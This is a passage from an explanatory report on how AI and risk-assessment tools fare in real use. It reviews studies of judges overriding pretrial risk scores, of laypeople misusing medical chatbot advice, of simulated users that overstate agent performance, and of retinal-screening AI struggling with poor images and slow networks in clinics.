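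Part of the explanation is that judges read the same score differently depending on the defendant's age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. The score still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Judges were discounting one of the tool's best predictors, and many would presumably defend doing so.

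The racial effects are harder to defend. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened the racial gap in sentences, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. The gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with a white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score.

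Virginia introduced another score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, and it did not recommend shorter ones for anyone. Sentences for these offenders nevertheless fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have made judges more confident in giving shorter sentences by protecting them from criticism, much as Albright argues for Kentucky. In interviews, many judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone who would not have. The explanation is plausible but untested.

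Judges may also have learned little from the nonviolent score. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. They attribute this to judges systematically departing from the recommendations, which suggests that the judges had other objectives.

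### Citing the score when it helps

Court records contain decisions but rarely the reasons for them. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States. Esthappan also spent 50 hours observing one of the courts and talked to prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers.

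Most of the judges interviewed welcomed risk scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, although the interviews began from the expectation that judges would do one or the other. One judge, called Garcia in the study, described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score who faced a battery charge involving a high-capacity ammunition magazine. The tool did not take weapons into account. By her own standards, she was correcting the tool's omissions in both cases.

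Other judges described using the score for reasons that had less to do with accuracy. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited it "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want". In the hearings that Esthappan observed, judges typically opened by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, they gave their own view of the case "despite" the score. Judges feared press coverage if they released someone who then hurt somebody, but faced no similar scrutiny for detaining someone who would have been harmless.

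Judges mentioned the score often in these hearings, but in some cases they may have used it only to explain a decision they had already reached. A designer who read only the transcripts might wrongly conclude that judges relied on it constantly. Interviews are good at revealing such motives, but they can't show how often each occurs or whether the resulting decisions were right. Judges may also describe their reasoning as more careful than it is.

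### A randomized trial in Dane County

None of these studies randomly assigned cases to judges with and without a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that came close to doing so. A court employee numbered cases in order of arrival, and the researchers used the numbers to make it essentially random whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime. A formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a promise to return. Judges could ignore the recommendation, and they had other information about each defendant whether or not they received the PSA.

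Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial. Their counts make it possible to see what judges did with each kind of recommendation:

| PSA recommendation | Did the judge see it? | Cases | Judge required cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | No | 344 | 149 (43%) |
| Cash bail | Yes | 335 | 173 (52%) |
| Signature bond | No | 599 | 89 (15%) |
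| Signature bond | Yes | 613 | 70 (11%) |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in about 76% of cases, but judges who had not seen it made the choice it recommended in about 70%. The recommendation therefore changed roughly one decision in eighteen. Some of those changes were toward requiring cash and others were away from it, so the share of defendants who had to post cash barely moved, from 25.2% to 25.6%.

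To find out whether the changed decisions were better, the researchers had to overcome the selective labels problem, which arises here because nobody can observe how a defendant required to post cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomization gets around this. Suppose there are two randomly assigned groups of 900 defendants, and judges release 700 in each group on signature bonds. Without the score, 140 of the 700 get into trouble and 560 do not. With the score, 130 get into trouble and 570 do not. Judges with the score therefore make 10 fewer mistakes of leniency. They also make 10 fewer mistakes of severity, because randomization gives both groups about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, and 10 more of them get one. That is 20 fewer mistakes in total, and nobody has to guess how the defendants who faced cash bail would have behaved. The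 method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told defendants about their scores and this changed their behavior.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the number of mistakes, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They found that a hypothetical court that always followed the PSA would have unnecessarily required cash bail from substantially more people than the judges did, and the difference was especially large for non-white defendants. A large language model deciding alone was also less accurate than the judges.

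Whether the data favor the judges or the PSA also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. For missed court dates, the data favor the judges if needlessly demanding cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to demand it from someone who then misses court. For violent crime, the data favor the judges even if needlessly demanding cash is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime.

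The comparison concerns the PSA's recommendations rather than its predictions. The county's formula set how much risk would trigger a recommendation of cash bail, and a more lenient formula applied to the same predictions might have done better. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method. The trial also covered the judges of only one county, and a court elsewhere can't assume that its own judges would respond in the same way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County cases to simulate additional judges and examine how biases in their responses would change the effect that such a trial measures.

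### Automation bias

Much of the worry about AI in courts concerns the opposite failure, automation bias, which is people's tendency to follow a machine's output when they should question it. If it were common among judges, decisions would move sharply toward the recommendations and stay there. In Dane County, decisions moved by about 6 percentage points, and in Kentucky and Virginia the tools' influence faded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance, though they want more studies that follow judges over time.

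An average can hide a minority who defer too much. Judge Brown told Esthappan that he liked to find out why a defendant had a high score and whether he agreed with it. But he also said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the rest of the file, which means he was most likely to rely on it when he had little chance to check it. This is automation bias caused by haste, and a court with heavier caseloads would probably have more of it.

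Surveys are a poor way to measure how much risk scores influence judges. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a risk score's recommendations. Such agreement is weak evidence of influence, because judges in Dane County made decisions that matched most of the recommendations they had never seen.

The effects are also fairly weak in laboratory experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. In another, published by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, participants who received advice predicted reoffending more accurately than a control group but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants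 differed by race.

Laboratory studies like Green and Chen's typically give participants a short description containing the same facts that the algorithm uses. This removes *U*, so participants cannot benefit from private knowledge. It also removes most of the noise of a real courtroom, which could make people's judgment look better than it is. Such experiments can show how people respond to advice, but not whether an experienced judge is right to reject it, so Green and Chen's result does not prove that people should defer to the algorithm.

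People may also follow a recommendation they doubt because rejecting it is risky for them. Albright quotes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a child go after a tool had labeled the case "high risk". Training the therapist to think more critically would not remove that fear. The same paper describes a health care algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients to extra care than equally sick white patients. The company replied that the recommendation was only one of many pieces of information that doctors would use. That reply relied on a hidden assumption about *h*, that doctors would correct the tool's mistakes. Albright's results from Kentucky make this doubtful, because the recommendation there changed judges' decisions even though they were free to weigh everything else they knew.

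Most of the tools in the court studies are simple point systems, so the findings may not apply to a language model that gives fluent reasons for its advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues did evaluate a language model, but only as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser.

### When overriding is right

Many critics of judicial discretion treat every override as a failure of *h*. Their best evidence is Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of bail decisions, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as defendants with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing dangerous people accused of minor offenses and jailing safer people accused of serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did. It copied their general habits but not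 their case-by-case variation, which suggests that much of that variation was noise. In simulations, following an algorithm that predicted misconduct could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%.

These gains assume that the algorithm makes the decisions, which it doesn't do in any of the courts described here. They also depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to make these estimates, but they had to try different assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

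RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* examines actual decisions. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If the groups handled similar defendants, the judges who overrode the recommendations more often were detaining many people without improving safety. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. But the study left half of the variation between judges unexplained, and judges who follow a tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect the results.

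Dane County appears to show the opposite, since following the PSA in every case would have made decisions worse. The direction of the overrides helps reconcile the two results. Most overrides in Dane County were lenient. When judges saw the recommendation, they granted signature bonds in 162 cases where the PSA advised cash and required cash in only 70 where it did not. In the RAND study, the judges who overrode often were the harsh ones, as they were in Kentucky. In Texas, according to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the overrides, which depends on how strict the recommendations are and whether judges depart from them in a lenient or harsh direction.

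The Dane County judges were more accurate than the PSA even without seeing its recommendations, and their advantage did not come from catching its mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges who saw the recommendations with judges who did not, and found no significant difference in how often they decided against the wrong ones.

A study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, also in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, comes closest to showing what makes a good override. Some judges outperformed the algorithm and others did worse. The researchers searched case reports for facts that the algorithm had not used. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups used information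 that the algorithm lacked, but the better judges picked out useful information (*U*) and the weaker ones picked out noise (*ε*). The study covered only 62 judges, so its evidence is suggestive.

It also counts a judge as right only if she predicts misconduct well. By that measure, Virginia's judges were wrong to be lenient with young offenders who had high scores. Someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft would say the judges were right and the state chose a score that measures the wrong thing. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because the two sides may agree about who will reoffend.

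When the dispute is about prediction, researchers need to know what information the judge had. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomized trial of the PSA, in Utah, where researchers recorded all the information available to judges when they decided. It compares the value of the outcomes that the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone would produce.

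## Wrong assumptions about the people who use a system directly

A judge usually has no part in producing the risk score they read, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache supplies the input *x* by choosing which symptoms to type. She is also the decision function *h*, because she then decides whether to see a doctor, and no professional checks either step.

A developer who tests a medical chatbot on complete descriptions of illnesses assumes that users know which facts matter and can tell a good answer from a bad one. The developer also assumes that users write much as the testers did, and that they will use the chatbot at all.

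### A trial of medical advice

The best evidence on the first two assumptions comes from a randomized trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a patient at home has to decide whether to seek care. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

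The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a control group or to a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. People in the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 answers. The conditions in an answer counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

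The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no user involved. Comparing the results shows where the right answers went missing:

| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

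The first loss happened during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message contained only part of the information needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations a model focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and in two others it added wrong suggestions to a correct answer.

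Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, and neither could have known how much the choice of words would affect the advice. In replies quoted in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), GPT-4o told one user to go to the emergency room, but told the other that the problem might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room.

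The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. If every user had repeated it, about 69% of final answers would have been correct, but the actual figure was at most about half that. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than picking at random from the model's suggestions. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

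The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action. Overall, 43% of those choices were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

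Fixing the first loss might not be enough. Suppose that better questions from the chatbot raised the share of conversations mentioning a relevant condition to 94.9%, the average for the models alone, but that users still passed on only about half of those conditions. About 48% of final answers would then include a relevant condition, which is no better than the control group probably did without a chatbot.

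The trial's main weakness is that participants were acting. They read about symptoms instead of feeling them, and they had little to lose from a wrong answer. A frightened patient might describe her pain more fully or leave more out. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which an internet search may work unusually well.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

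An exam question avoids both losses. Its author has already selected and organized the facts that matter, which users failed to do in the first loss. The exam then grades the model's answer directly, so nobody has to understand it or choose among several suggestions. A high score is good evidence about *f*, but it provides almost no evidence about either of the user's jobs.

The second test used simulated users, which are language models that play the part of a person to test another system. Each simulated patient received a scenario, asked one of the three models for help and answered the same two questions as the human participants. Across 300 conversations, simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did.

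Besides being too easy, the simulated test did not identify the scenarios in which people would struggle. On a line relating simulated results to people's results, a slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in simulation corresponded to a 10-point difference among people. The slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action. Simulated patients also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people given the same scenario differed in their decisions.

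### Have later models narrowed the gap?

All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether people would benefit. Recent models can do well on their own. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. No patients took part, so the test could not measure either loss.

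The largest later study with real users, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), concerns the first loss. Google ran the experiment in its Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. Each of the 13,917 participants discussed their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and two of these followed the standard questions that doctors learn for taking a patient's history.

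Breda and colleagues counted a list as accurate if its top five entries included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a health care provider. The versions with standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions were accurate in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. All five used the same model, so the improvement came from how the versions gathered information.

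This suggests that a developer can reduce the first loss without waiting for a better model. The evidence is limited because only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered or misunderstood it. The study also graded the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so it does not measure the second loss.

The second loss may persist. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The physicians clearly distinguished between the three, while the laypeople rated all of them favorably, with little difference. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten laypeople, mostly young Europeans, are too few to represent the public. But if the pattern holds, a more accurate and complete answer could be less useful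 to the person who asked, because it is harder to understand.

Medical training may help people benefit from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The students, typically in their eighth semester, knew enough to recognize a plausible diagnosis when the model offered it. But training does not guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a trial in which practicing physicians gained little from such help.

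A trial in China could provide a better answer. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes a comparison between the chatbot DeepSeek and ordinary search engines, with a target of 6,360 participants. Each person guesses what is wrong, uses the assigned tool and then answers again, so the researchers can measure how much the tool changes the answer. The entry gives July 2025 as the completion date but contains no results. For now, there is good evidence that chatbots can draw out more of what users know, but not that users have become better at using the answers.

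### Advice before questions

A chatbot that can interview patients well may not do so unless told to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary patient who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and shows how ChatGPT answered such a message in July 2026. The reply suggested sips of fluid and bland food, listed warning signs, and asked about major medical conditions only at the end. A patient with diabetes who had skipped an insulin injection might have stopped reading by then. She could have diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acid in the blood, and go to bed thinking she had food poisoning.

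Hua and colleagues use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between such a message and a usable description of the problem. Doctors close this gap by asking questions, but medical benchmarks usually begin after that work is done. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors who had read the referral letter and taken a history already had the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

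The researchers wrote four cases that start with a vague, harmless-sounding complaint and become alarming as the patient says more. They ran each case on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The researchers then repeated the cases with a short instruction to ask about urgent symptoms first, challenge unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. This time, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice.

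The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it changed what the models found out. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply without the instruction, and only one did with it. Yet the models usually responded well once they had the relevant facts. Even without the instruction, they corrected 8 of 9 unsafe plans that patients stated, such as massaging a leg that might contain a blood clot. Most of the danger comes from facts that the patient does not think to mention and the model does not ask about.

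The exception was the case that began with "chest hurt", in which all three models immediately gave emergency warnings and asked questions, with or without the instruction. So the patients who were least aware that something serious was wrong got the least careful responses.

The experiment is only a demonstration, with four cases that Hua and colleagues chose to expose the problem. They ran each combination once and wrote both the instruction and the scoring rules. They also accept that some early advice is harmless. But the experiment shows that a few sentences from a developer can change a hidden assumption about users, in this case that they will volunteer important information.

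### ChatGPT Health and the exam format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. It is meant partly to suggest how urgently a user should see a clinician, a judgement known as triage. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 30 scenarios, each written with and without findings such as laboratory results. Details such as the patient's race and sex were also varied, which gave 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

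The chatbot recommended waiting up to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). That figure attracted wide attention, but the 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot recommended emergency care every time.

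Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that in borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when the patient mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Irrelevant medical details also affected the responses. When a patient described suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses, but in none of 16 when the same message included normal laboratory results.

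They argue that real users would probably fare worse, because the test messages were clear and complete. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test also prevented the chatbot from behaving normally, by requiring it to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

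In their first study, they wrote their own cases and found that the answer format could greatly change the recommendation. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. They concluded in an early version of their paper that natural conversation rescues triage.

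They then ran the 60 original cases through six models, and the result reversed. They used both the original wording and versions in patients' everyday language, and asked for either a letter or a free answer:

| Patient's message | Model's answer | Acceptable on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, under exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
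| Everyday language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Everyday language | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The share of emergencies that the models rated too low varied threefold, although the medical facts stayed the same. Part of this variation comes from scoring. Every free-text answer that counted as an error on these cases told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level for same-day care, so the language models that graded the answers put them under "within 24 to 48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues say they cannot fully separate this effect from real changes in the advice.

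The reply is good evidence against using 51.6% as an estimate of how often the chatbot fails people in an emergency. But its tests did not include ChatGPT Health, so they don't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies well. Results were also poor in every format for one asthma case described only by its symptoms. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers did not think that case was an emergency, so some of the dispute is between clinicians.

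About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency conditional on something the patient had to check or report, such as telling her to go to the emergency department if her blood sugar was above a certain level. This advice is sensible on the assumption that she owns a meter, reads the whole answer and follows it. However, Bean and colleagues' participants often left even a correct suggestion out of their final answer. Neither side of this dispute observed a patient receiving the advice, so neither can say how often it would get someone to hospital in time.

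### Testing with simulated customers

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use simulated users instead. Two 2026 studies checked how well simulated users stand in for people in settings outside medicine. Both used τ-bench, a test for AI agents that handle customer service. The agent talks to a customer, consults a database and changes orders or bookings according to the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the correct state and gives the customer the required information.

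In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first ran each shopping task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then selected 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the customer's place. On the tasks that had failed in all five simulations, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On those that had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded with 39.0% instead of the expected 60%.

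Chance explains some of the first gap. Five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 20% will all fail about a third of the time, so some tasks probably looked harder than they were. But it does not explain why the simulation suited some groups better than others, because everyone worked on tasks from the same set.

Among Americans, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% compared with 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. Because the study recruited by race as well as dialect, it cannot show how much of the gap comes from the way people write.

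Tests with simulated customers did not reveal this difference. The gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, measured at each level of difficulty, averaged 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Because the researchers balanced the difficulty levels, the simulated success rate averaged 50%. A developer who compared this with the 50.6% success rate for Standard American English speakers might conclude that the simulation was accurate, while overestimating the success rate for African American Vernacular English speakers by more than 10 points. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% and did not differ significantly from those of either American group.

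*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was.

Simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones because they were more polite and gave more information. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A person may write only that she needs help with a return, while a simulated customer tends to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong, whereas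 simulated customers often tried another approach.

More capable models did not reliably make more realistic customers. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how people behave, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. This small experiment doesn't rule out that better instructions could help. Four models specially trained to imitate people did no better, and the agent did worse with them than with real customers, probably because those models had trouble following the task.

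A company could test its agent with hundreds of real people and still misjudge it by relying on an automatic score that defines success poorly. When τ-bench's automatic check recorded a failure, the person who had played the customer judged the task successful 70.6% of the time. When the check recorded a success, people disagreed or called it only partial in 33% of cases.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. That would be much cheaper than testing everything with people, and it would catch an agent that succeeds only with cooperative customers. The human sample would have to include the groups the company serves, since testing only speakers of Standard American English would have missed the largest gap Seshadri and colleagues found. Even then, participants in both studies were acting out written instructions,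 and a real customer may be less sure of what she wants.

### Whether people use it at all

Most of these studies made sure that people used the system. Bean and colleagues, for example, paid participants £2.25 each and required those with a chatbot to consult it at least once per scenario. Outside a trial, people can ignore the system. In Breda and colleagues' study, which did not pay participants, 40,000 Fitbit users enrolled but 13,917, or about 35%, completed a conversation. Many of the others may have had no symptoms to discuss.

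Low use is harder to dismiss when a system is meant for everyone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) describes a randomized trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools that offered the online learning platform Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, and the program produced small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor.

The result is weak evidence of how much the tutor helps a pupil who uses it. Suppose it raises a regular user's test score by five points, but only one pupil in ten becomes a regular user. The average gain across the school is then half a point, which a trial could easily miss. Doubling the benefit to each user would raise the average gain to one point, while persuading half the pupils to use the existing tutor regularly would raise it to two and a half. A developer who measures only the quality of the tutor's explanations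 would probably try to increase the benefit to each user, because that measure leaves out the pupils who never ask the tutor anything.

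## Wrong assumptions about the workplace and its equipment

Even people who want to use a system can't get much from it if their photographs are too dark, the internet fails or nobody is free to answer an alert. Developers usually test a model on good images and complete records, with no patients waiting. These conditions belong to *D* in the relation *D, S ⊨ R*, and any of them may not hold in a clinic. The best evidence comes from medicine.

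### Light and cameras

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if it is not caught early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

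For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched screenings and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a deep learning model. The model was trained on high-quality scans, and its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a certain quality. Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected images. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) adds that clinics lacked rooms where staff could take good enough pictures.

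Rejecting poor images is a sensible precaution because a dark patch can hide disease, but each rejection creates work for the clinic. Many published accuracy figures leave out the rejected images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies excluded unreadable images from their results.

A change of camera can also affect a model's performance. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a commercial model built from images that experts took with table-top hospital cameras after drops had widened the patients' pupils. In India, field workers with little training went from house to house and took images with a handheld camera, without using drops. On images of 20,489 eyes, the model correctly labeled only 62.7% of those that needed a referral, and fewer than a third of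 the eyes it marked for referral needed one.

This is distribution shift, and suitable data can help. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on handheld pictures that field workers took at 20 Indian sites. The model found 93.9% of the cases that needed referral. The two studies used different test images, so comparing their results shows only roughly how much the new data helped.

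Wealthy countries have the same problem. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

### The network

Google's model ran on remote computers, so the Thai clinics had to upload every photograph. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds and that the connection sometimes failed. With one image per eye, uploading alone would take two to three minutes per patient and limit a clinic with one connection to between 20 and 30 patients an hour. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened only ten in the first two hours. That is 12 minutes per patient, which is more than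 slow uploads alone can explain. Outages and retaken photographs probably account for some of the difference.

*A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes a way to upload fewer images. A small model on the clinic's own computer sorts the images first, and the clinic uploads only those that seem to need a referral, for a larger model to grade. If the small model flags 30 of every 100 images, the clinic avoids 70 uploads, and patients with normal results don't have to wait for an upload. The researchers tested the design on a public collection of stored images and estimated the savings, so nobody yet knows how it would work in a clinic with a bad connection.

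### Travel and follow-up care

Screening prevents blindness only if patients with bad results get treatment. Under the original rules of the Thai study, a patient whose photograph the model rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work, and it frustrated nurses who believed the patient's eyes were healthy.

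The researchers changed the rule during the study. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records so they could check whether a referral was necessary. This spared some patients a journey without any change to the model.

Quick results can also make patients more likely to attend a referral appointment. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial of 275 patients who needed a referral according to an AI system. Researchers randomly assigned them to hear this at once or to wait until a person had graded their images. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference only just reached statistical significance.

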